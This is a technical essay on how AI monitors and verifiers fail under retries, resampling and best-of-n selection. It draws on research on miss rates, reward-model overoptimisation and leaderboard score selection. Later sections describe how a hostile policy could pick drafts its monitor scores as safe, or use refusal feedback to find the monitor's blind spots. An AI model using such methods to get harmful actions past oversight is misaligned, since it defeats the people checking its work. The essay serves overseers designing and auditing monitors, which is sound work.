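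In the group that needed the most attempts, one model judge found half as many wrong solutions as the human experts, and the other found a quarter as many. This fits the conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting and that their errors are correlated. An operator who saved money by using such a judge instead of humans to audit late passes would probably see the risk rising but underestimate its size.

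In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with a wrong one, "0", on 20 percent of problems. The verifier would approve a solution to those problems only if it reached "0", so the researchers knew that any such approval was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B produced a matching solution for 4.3 percent of the corrupted problems with two attempts per problem, and for 28.1 percent with 16. From the two-attempt result, the basic law in the previous section predicts about 30 percent for 16 attempts, if the two training runs were otherwise alike.

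They also proved that the expected share of wrong answers among first passes rises with the number of attempts needed. The proof assumes a verifier that accepts every correct answer and has the same miss rate q on every problem. Before the first attempt, it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that an answer is wrong if it is the first to pass, on attempt N, works out to

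qN / (1 + qN)

With q = 5 percent, this is 4.8 percent on the first attempt, 20 percent on the fifth and 50 percent on the twentieth. It approaches 100 percent as N grows, whereas the share in the two-type example levels off at 31.5 percent. The results differ because the proof allows for tasks that the policy almost never solves, while in the example the policy makes a harmless proposal one time in ten even on the risky tasks.

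### Why more draws stop helping

Stroebl and colleagues showed that when a system draws many candidates for the same task and submits one that passed, its accuracy cannot exceed the verifier's precision (the share of passed answers that are right), however much computing it uses. This is because resampling doesn't separate the right answers that passed from the wrong ones. If a stronger model's first answers are right more often than a weaker model's passed answers, the weaker model cannot catch up by resampling.

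Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that one draw is acceptable, τ the chance that the verifier passes an acceptable draw, and q the miss rate. Then a = τp is the chance that one draw is acceptable and passes, and s = a + q(1 − p) is the chance that one draw passes at all. If the system draws N candidates and submits a random one of those that passed, the chance S_N that it submits an acceptable one is

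S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing draws that are acceptable, which is the verifier's precision on that task. It does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Picking at random among the candidates that passed is equivalent to shuffling all the candidates and taking the first that passes, so the formula also covers a system that stops at its first pass. A system that submits the highest-scoring candidate has a different limit.

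On the risky tasks from the example, p = 0.1, τ = 0.98 and q = 0.05, so a = 0.098, s = 0.143 and the ceiling is 68.5 percent:

| Draws | At least one harmless action drawn | Harmless action submitted | Harmful action submitted | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 53.9% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 65.4% | 30.0% | 4.6% |
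| 50 | 99.5% | 68.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

With 50 draws, the policy has almost certainly produced a harmless action, but the system still submits a harmful one nearly a third of the time. Extra draws reduce the number of cases where nothing passes and nothing is submitted, but the harmful share of submissions is the same in every row.

The ceiling hardly matters when the number of draws is small. Iyengar proves that, compared with a verifier that has the same false alarms but no misses, misses lower the success rate by at most the number of draws times the average miss rate. With ten draws and a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the success rate falls by at most one percentage point.

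For a set of uneven tasks, the limit is the average of the tasks' individual ceilings, and it can be lower than the precision measured on single tries. In the two-type example, 99.7 percent of first-try passes are harmless, but that share falls toward 98.4 percent as the number of draws grows. This happens because risky tasks contribute few of the first-try passes, but with enough draws every risky task ends in a submission.

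Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also state that unlimited resampling converges to the verifier's precision. They define "verifier gain" as that precision minus the model's accuracy without a verifier. On the risky tasks above, the gain would be 58.5 percentage points, so a verifier with low precision can still be very useful. To test the measure, they paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers and let each solver try up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement much better at ten attempts than at three, as one would expect of a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

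Majority voting over repeated readings can raise the ceiling, but Iyengar shows that it lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. With nine readings by randomly chosen language-model judges, the average ceiling stayed at about 72 percent on the mathematics benchmark where the judges shared many of their mistakes, but rose from 57 to 64 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

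An overseer can also set a stricter threshold, though how strict it should be depends partly on the number of tries. In Iyengar's data on software agents, a language model acted as a verifier and scored each proposed bug fix. When the agent had only one attempt, refusing every fix that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the verifier refused some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing a threshold used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The method counts an unresolved issue and a bad fix as equally poor results, so an overseer who fears harm more than delay would want to be strict from the start.

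### When another try stops being worth it

Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts are best when submitting a wrong program does more damage than submitting nothing. They drew 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. A correct submission earned one point, a wrong one that had passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and submitting nothing earned zero. They shuffled the programs 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each limit on attempts.

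Even with computing treated as free, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. When the loss from a miss was four times the gain from a correct program, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the loss was large enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. The results varied between models for reasons that could not be identified. With further attempts, misses became much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but increased only gradually for the Code Llama models, which could therefore make more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains.

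If a bad result that passes does r times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, another try is worthwhile only if the share of passing results expected to be bad on that try is below 1/(1 + r). In the two-type model of Llama 3.1 8B, the shares for the first three tries are 16, 42 and 58 percent, which means stopping after two tries if r = 1 and after one if r = 2. In the agent example, suppose one harmful action does as much harm as 20 harmless ones do good. The threshold is then 4.8 percent, so the first try is worthwhile but the second, with an expected harmful share of 5.9 percent, is not.

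The cost ratio for an AI agent with access to important systems could be far higher than 20 to 1, and it is hard to estimate. The figure of "fewer than ten" comes from small programming problems and models from 2024 or earlier. An operator can reuse the method, but needs their own figures for the costs and for the shares of actions that are harmful.

### Stronger policies and fixed tests

Two findings about stronger models seem to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be correct if they came from stronger models. But Iyengar, using only public data from many earlier experiments on 26 models and seven benchmarks, found that stronger models' wrong programs passed more often. On HumanEval, with the same standard and hidden tests that Stroebl and colleagues used, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose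 from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Across the 17 models tested, this share rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy. Ten models showed the same pattern on a second programming benchmark.

Both results are true because they are different conditional probabilities. Iyengar measured the chance that a wrong program passes, which is the miss rate, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the chance that a passing program is wrong, which is one minus precision. The difference is easy to overlook because both papers use the phrase "false positive rate" and Iyengar describes the HumanEval result as a replication.

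A strong model's mistakes can be much harder to catch and still make up a smaller share of the programs that pass, because it makes far fewer of them. Here is an example with invented accuracies. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs and gets 100 right. If 1.5 percent of its 900 wrong programs pass, about 14 wrong programs get through, or 12 percent of everything that passed. A strong model also writes 1,000 programs and gets 870 right. If 31 percent of its 130 wrong programs pass, about 40 get through, but they are only 4.4 percent of everything that passed.

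An overseer choosing a model for honest work cares mostly about precision, but one worried about a policy that is trying to do harm should look at the miss rate. If a policy submits only bad actions, its precision is zero whatever its abilities, and the miss rate alone determines how many of those actions get through.

Language models used as verifiers also miss a larger share of wrong answers when the answers come from stronger models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the answers of all 15. As the solvers became stronger, the judges caught a much smaller share of wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of the right ones. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the judges caught wrong answers, so it probably doesn't explain the drop,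 and strong models seem instead to make subtler mistakes.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checks on difficult mathematics, found the same with more capable models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. Operators who use a small, cheap model to monitor a more capable one may have the same problem.

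For verifiers that give a score, the problem may be easier to fix. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its 8B version on 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With the same threshold for both Llama models, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine of the 19, which is what chance would give. The reward models had been scoring both the right and wrong answers of the larger model higher, and a higher threshold for that model cancelled the difference.

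This adjustment needs a sample of acceptable outputs from the new policy but no examples of its bad ones, which are much rarer in ordinary use. It guarantees only that the stronger model's wrong answers no longer have an advantage, so the miss rate may still be high. The evidence comes from one pair of related models on one benchmark, so an operator should check that the result holds for their own monitor.

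Pass/fail tests can't be adjusted in this way. A program must already pass every one of the standard HumanEval tests to be accepted, so an operator can only make the check stricter by writing more tests.

An operator therefore has to measure a monitor again whenever the policy changes, even if the monitor itself is the same, using test actions from the new policy. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical study of several checks in a row, treats the miss rate as a property of each wrong output and defines its distribution over the generator's own errors. A verifier can do very well on artificial errors, or on errors from another generator, and still pass many of the mistakes its own generator tends to make. For example, if a monitor refused 300 planted actions written by last year's model, that result may not hold for this year's model.

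### Careless and deliberate errors

All of these results assume careless errors, meaning that the policy's mistakes are unrelated to what the monitor can detect. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, states this assumption and then drops it. If a generator instead optimises for acceptance, the relevant miss rate is the highest that any method of producing wrong outputs could achieve. The earlier monitor, which always passes a particular twentieth of bad actions, has an average miss rate of 5 percent, but its worst-case miss rate is 100 percent, reached when every bad action comes from that twentieth.

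The harmful shares in the first table do not carry over to a deliberate policy either. They assume the policy proposes harm at a fixed rate on each kind of task, whatever the monitor has refused. A deliberate policy can choose when to propose something harmful, so the share after one refusal could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and a pass on the first try is no longer reassuring. Iyengar's formula also assumes the draws for a task are independent, which is false when a policy plans its next attempt around the last refusal. The best numbers of attempts that Stroebl and colleagues found depend on the policy sometimes producing good work, and the best number would be zero for a policy that never does.

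The ceiling also applies to deliberate errors, since a monitor that passes some bad actions cannot make its passes fully trustworthy. The exception is a check whose misses do not depend on who produced the output. *Odds Law* gives the examples of proof checkers and type systems, which enforce rules about how parts of a program fit together. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however hard the prover searched for one that would pass. Learned reward models often lack this property, and they can miss errors far more often when a policy selects its actions to pass than they do, on average, when the errors are careless.

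## What changes when the system submits the candidate the monitor scores best?

In the last section, the system submitted either the first candidate that passed or a random one that passed. In best-of-n, it submits the highest-scoring of n candidates. Developers use this to get better answers from a model without retraining it. The scorer is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A monitor can also be the scorer if the sign of its suspicion score is reversed, so that the least suspicious action scores highest.

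If the monitor also applies a threshold, the best-scoring of n candidates passes exactly when at least one of the n would have passed. The chance that something gets through is therefore the same as for n separate tries against a fixed monitor, but the candidate that gets through can differ. A random pick among the candidates that passed is only as trustworthy as the average pass, which is why precision set a ceiling on resampling. The top scorer can be better or worse than that, depending on why it scored so high.

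### Quality plus noise

Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality X plus independent noise Z. A candidate can then score high because it is good or because its noise happened to be large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a candidate with score s when X and Z both follow normal distributions:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

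If X and Z both average zero, the expected quality is a fixed share of the score, and that share is quality's part of the total variance. For example, let quality have a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 3. Scores then have a standard deviation of 2, and a quarter of any high score comes from quality:

| Candidates | Expected best score | Part from quality | Part from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
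| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less to the expected best score than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the standard result that the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most √(2 ln n), and is close to this bound for very large n. For 1,000 draws, the bound is 3.72 and the expected maximum is 3.24.

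In this example, selecting from more drafts never hurts, and it makes the overseer safer. If an action counts as harmful when its true quality is more than one standard deviation below average, 16 percent of all drafts are harmful, but about 0.6 percent of the top-scoring drafts from sets of 100 are. The winner's score still greatly exaggerates its quality. If the monitor rescored the winner with fresh noise, the second score would average 1.25, compared with 5.02 for the first.

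### Measuring how hard a system selects

Researchers usually measure selection pressure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs y of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

Here Q is the policy's ordinary distribution of outputs and P is the distribution of what it submits after selecting. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as submissions concentrate on outputs the policy rarely produces.

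For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the policy's ordinary outputs that a candidate outscores. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n candidates can win and the other n − 1 must then score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. Since log u averages −1/n over winners, this works out to

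KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If no candidates tie, this gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. By this measure, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about as much pressure as going from 10 to 100.

KL divergence is less useful for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself to score higher, produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise in score.

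### When more selection makes the result worse

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, overoptimisation means selecting so strongly for an imperfect score that true quality levels off or falls.

Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements of it. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. A small scorer then picked the winner among n answers, and the gold model graded that winner. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gain in gold score over an unselected answer followed

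R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rise and β the later decline. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. By this formula, if a scorer did best with 100 candidates, the gain would vanish only at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

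One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small scorer picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 candidates, the small scorer picked an answer about a tornado. Its score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the small scorer picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge". The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

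With larger scorers, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the scorer's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This result fits poorly with the last section's evidence that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. But it comes from only two policies, both from the GPT-3 generation, so it is weak support for assuming that a monitor will hold up equally well against a stronger policy.

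The formula for normal noise cannot produce a decline, because under it expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selecting outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate scorer. When they allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, it often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

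### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and selection may use a KL divergence of at most K. The expected gain in true quality is then at most

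σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. Without selection, the choice of response is independent of its quality, so the expected gain is zero. By a standard inequality, a shift of size K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other part limits what the scorer could have learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any other response, so its expected quality is the average. Even a scorer that used the data perfectly could therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit comes from the information in the data,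 so a better training method cannot raise it. Aouad and colleagues also show that a scorer can come within a constant factor of the limit. Comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking, and the scorer can then choose the best relevant one.

For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the two limits meet when n is roughly proportional to pM. If p is 10 percent, they meet at about 330 candidates for a scorer trained on 600 comparisons, with a maximum gain of 3.1σ. With 300,000 comparisons, they meet at about 160,000 candidates and 4.7σ. Multiplying the data by 500 supports about 500 times as many candidates but raises the maximum gain by only about 50 percent. Selecting from more candidates than the number where the limits meet cannot raise the maximum gain and risks overoptimisation. An operator can't use the formula to find a safe n, because p is a simplification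 that would be hard to measure, but the formula suggests how n should change as the training data grow.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and three scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest scorer, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score reached. Curves in log M, √M and M accounted for 99.0, 80 and 57 percent. For the two larger scorers, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over all three alternatives. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95 or 96 percent.

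The results firmly rule out fast growth with data, but they don't establish the exact form of the slow growth. They also cover only the height of the peak, not the number of candidates needed to reach it, so the advice about K rests on the theory. No human judged any of the responses. The gold model's scores were somewhat skewed, not normal as the theory assumes, which suggests that the law can hold even when its assumptions aren't met exactly.

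### Only the top of the score range matters

The best-scoring of many candidates nearly always comes from the top of the score range. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1 percent nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect on quality. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs that score higher than exactly a share u of the policy's outputs. The expected quality of the best-scoring of n candidates is then the average of Q(u) weighted by n·u^(n−1), the density of the winner's position. The paper proves that expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere as u rises. How far the best-scoring candidate can be trusted therefore depends on how reliable the scorer is at the top of its range, even if it ranks ordinary outputs well.

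Small tests can easily miss flaws that affect only a scorer's highest scores. Suppose a scorer is reliable except in its top 0.1 percent. The highest-scoring candidate falls in that unreliable range 1 percent of the time with ten candidates, 10 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. A curve that rises over 100 candidates is therefore little evidence of what happens with 1,000, and Gui and colleagues advise never extending such a curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

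What happens at the top depends heavily on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Imagine two kinds of candidate, with true quality 1 and 0, and three scorers whose errors have different distributions. The Laplace distribution has fatter tails than the normal one, and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much fatter tails still. The table gives the number of times more likely a score is for a good candidate than for a bad one:

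| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score is almost proof of quality. With Student's t errors, huge errors are nearly as common as slightly smaller ones, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for errors that are independent of quality, when quality has an upper and a lower limit. As the number of candidates grows, the expected quality of the top-scoring one climbs toward the maximum if errors are normal, levels off at a lower value if they follow a Laplace distribution, and returns to the average of an unselected output if they have heavy tails like Student's t.

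In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a related danger in reinforcement learning. If a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. This requires almost no KL divergence and brings no gain in quality, so a cap on KL divergence does not prevent it. They examined two reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

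Best-of-n is less exposed to this extreme form. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of distributions, the winner's expected score grows no faster than a power of log n. Even with this limit on the score, the gain in quality still disappears as n grows for some distributions in that class, because their tails are heavy enough for Gui and colleagues' result to apply.

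### When bad candidates vary more than good ones

Selection can also go wrong with normal errors if the errors are larger on bad candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the correct ones win small contests and the wrong ones win large ones. With means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the two sides draw level at about

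n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct answers score two points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but at about seven if it is 2. The formula is a rough approximation, especially for so few candidates, but a modest increase in the spread of wrong answers can turn a safe amount of search into a harmful one.

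Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also built an early-stopping rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents correct answers, and stops when the number of answers drawn passes the estimated crossover. Where accuracy fell with more candidates, the rule recovered some of the loss and saved computation. It needs no correctness labels, but assuming that the higher-scoring group is correct would be dangerous with a policy that may be hostile.

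Actual declines were rare in the experiments by Gui and colleagues, who tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four top-scoring answers were worse than the average answer. All six involved writing code. One model was most accurate with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others were most accurate with no selection and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so a large scorer isn't necessarily safe. In the six bad combinations, using half the data to set a limit on the number of candidates and applying that limit to the other half gained 9.2 points over best-of-32.

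These findings are consistent with Yano and colleagues' data. A larger variance among wrong answers leads to a decline only when there are enough candidates, and 32 may be too few. Code is also one of the main things AI agents produce, so "rare" is less reassuring to someone overseeing agents than six in 65 suggests.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary accuracy tests reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues found that a scorer's general accuracy at ranking answers was almost as good as a measurement of the top scores at predicting where a limit on n would help. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) concludes that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how good a scorer is for training a policy. Scorers that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests, yet usually produced worse policies. The results probably differ because Gui and colleagues selected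 from a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the policy toward answers the scorer has never seen.

### A leaderboard where developers could pick their best score

The same effect appears when companies choose which test results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users vote between two anonymous answers, and each model's score comes from its wins and losses. Because the number of votes is limited, the score is the model's true standing plus noise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that some developers could test many private versions of a model and release only the best. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

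The paper simulates how much a developer could gain by submitting the best-scoring of several versions. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but its description of the simulation gives about 50 points from twenty. Both figures cannot be right for the same simulation. On average, the best of ten normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87. A gain of about 100 points from ten versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, while about 50 points from twenty implies about 27.

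LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to this assumption in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulated gain depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose, not on data from the leaderboard. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It also argues that helping developers find their best version is a legitimate use of a benchmark. That argument holds for the part of the gain that comes from real differences in quality. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, complained that an earlier LMArena reply had skipped over the practice of publishing only the best of many scores.

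Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If the margins are 95 percent intervals, the higher of two scores for identical models is about six points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and those scores alone don't show how much of the 38-point difference was due to quality.

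If a developer tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes help because their noise is independent of the noise that helped the model win. An overseer can do the same by having the monitor, or a separate one, score the selected action again. As with majority voting, this corrects chance errors but not blind spots that affect both scores.

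### From reward scores to suspicion scores

The mathematics carries over directly, because best-of-n depends only on how the scorer ranks the candidates. But many monitors give coarse ratings, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Once several candidates tie at the lowest suspicion rating, generating more adds no selection pressure, so the formula log n − (n − 1)/n overstates it.

The measurements apply less well to monitors. Research on reward models mostly reports average quality, while an overseer may care about one disastrous action in 10,000. Selection can raise the average and still favour a rare kind of harmful action that the monitor rates as very safe. Aouad and colleagues' limit concerns how much selection can improve results with a given amount of data. It suggests that a monitor trained on a few hundred examples of bad actions can't guide much search, but it doesn't quantify the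 harm.

An operator who audits refusals and close calls will learn how well the monitor separates good actions from bad ones near its threshold. But when the system searches privately and submits the candidate the monitor scores best, that candidate ends up far from the threshold, among the actions with the lowest suspicion scores. The operator has to audit some of those actions to find out whether the monitor can be trusted there.

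The effect of selection depends most on whether the policy is hostile. In the example with quality and noise, selection made the overseer safer because the drafts differed in true quality. If a hostile policy drafts only harmful actions, all equally bad, selection can only exploit the monitor's errors. Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of such actions independently and the policy can compute the monitor's score for its own drafts. The best of 100 drafts then passes 99.4 percent of the time. At least one of 100 retries would pass equally often, but with selection a success leaves no refusals in the log. A policy without access to the score would have to use a substitute scorer, which works only to the extent that it makes the same mistakes as the monitor.

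None of the experiments with reward models tested a policy that could deliberately manipulate its scorer. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to do this, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

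## How much does the monitor's reply help the next try?

In the last section, the system had a score for every draft. A system that retries usually learns much less from the monitor. In the most limited case, it gets the same "refused" message every time.

Suppose each refusal tells the policy only that the try was refused, and the process ends at the first pass. Then even a capable policy could have chosen all ten of its tries in advance, because it always sees one refusal before its second try, two before its third, and so on, whatever the monitor is like. The monitor only determines which try ends the process.

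*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) makes this point about scientists who test one hypothesis after another on the same data. If a scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed, and stops at the first success, they could list their hypotheses in advance by assuming that each one fails. The list would begin with exactly the hypotheses they would have tested for real.

Suppose the policy tries t bad actions from a fixed list. Let ε be the highest chance that any one bad action has of passing, calculated over everything the policy doesn't know about the monitor. The chance that at least one of the t actions passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most tε. With ε = 0.0001, the chance that at least one of ten actions passes is at most 0.1 percent.

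The policy learns something from each refusal, but the bound already accounts for this. Suppose the monitor would pass exactly one of 10,000 candidate actions, and the policy doesn't know which. Each refusal eliminates a candidate, so the chance of success on the next try rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,999, and so on. The chance of success within t tries is then t in 10,000. A policy that remembers its refusals is therefore certain to succeed within 10,000 tries, while resampling, which can draw the same candidate twice, succeeds only 63 percent of the time. Over ten tries, the two methods have almost the same chance of success.

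Unlike the miss rate q, ε depends on what information the policy has. If a monitor misses 5 percent of bad actions because of a blind spot, and that information identifies the blind spot, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Secret randomness in the monitor is one way to keep ε small.

The equivalence also makes testing easier. Evaluators can answer "refused" to every proposal, record the policy's ten proposals, and run the monitor on the whole list afterwards. They can reuse the recording for any other monitor or threshold, because the policy would have made the same proposals. The method fails if the refusals differ from one another.

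### What a more detailed reply can add

If the 10,000 candidates are numbered and each refusal includes the word "higher" or "lower", the policy can halve the range with each try. Its first guess is always the same number, its second is one of two, and its third is one of four. Ten tries can therefore reach 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different numbers, which raises the chance of success from 0.1 percent without the hints to 10.2 percent. Fourteen tries are always enough to find the right number.

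In general, if a refusal can take r different forms, t tries can branch into 1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1) possible candidates. Multiplying this number by ε gives the new bound. With ε = 0.0001, the highest possible chance of a miss is:

| Reply to each refusal | 2 tries | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refused" only | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| One extra bit | 0.03% | 0.07% | 10.2% |
| One of 20 rules | 0.21% | 4.2% | no limit |
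| One of 100 scores | 1.0% | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the bound exceeds 100 percent and so rules nothing out.

The reasoning comes from the description-length argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). Suppose someone makes a choice after seeing one of N possible replies, and that for each reply, fixed in advance, the resulting choice would turn out badly with probability at most β. Then the choice actually made turns out badly with probability at most Nβ. This is because a bad outcome requires at least one of the N possible choices to be bad, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances. A reply k bits long has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the bound.

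For a retrying policy, the "reply" is the whole history so far, and a bad outcome is a harmful action that passes. If each refusal carries one extra bit, there are 2^(i−1) possible histories before try i, for a total of 1,023 over ten tries. If the policy makes random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices, and so to their average. The argument doesn't depend on how capable the policy is.

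A higher bound means a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't show that any policy will reach that bound. If the extra bit were a coin flip unrelated to the monitor, the formula would still give 10.2 percent, but the policy's real chance would stay at or below 0.1 percent. In the guessing game, by contrast, every reply is as useful as it could be. The usefulness of a real explanation falls somewhere between these extremes and can only be determined by experiment.

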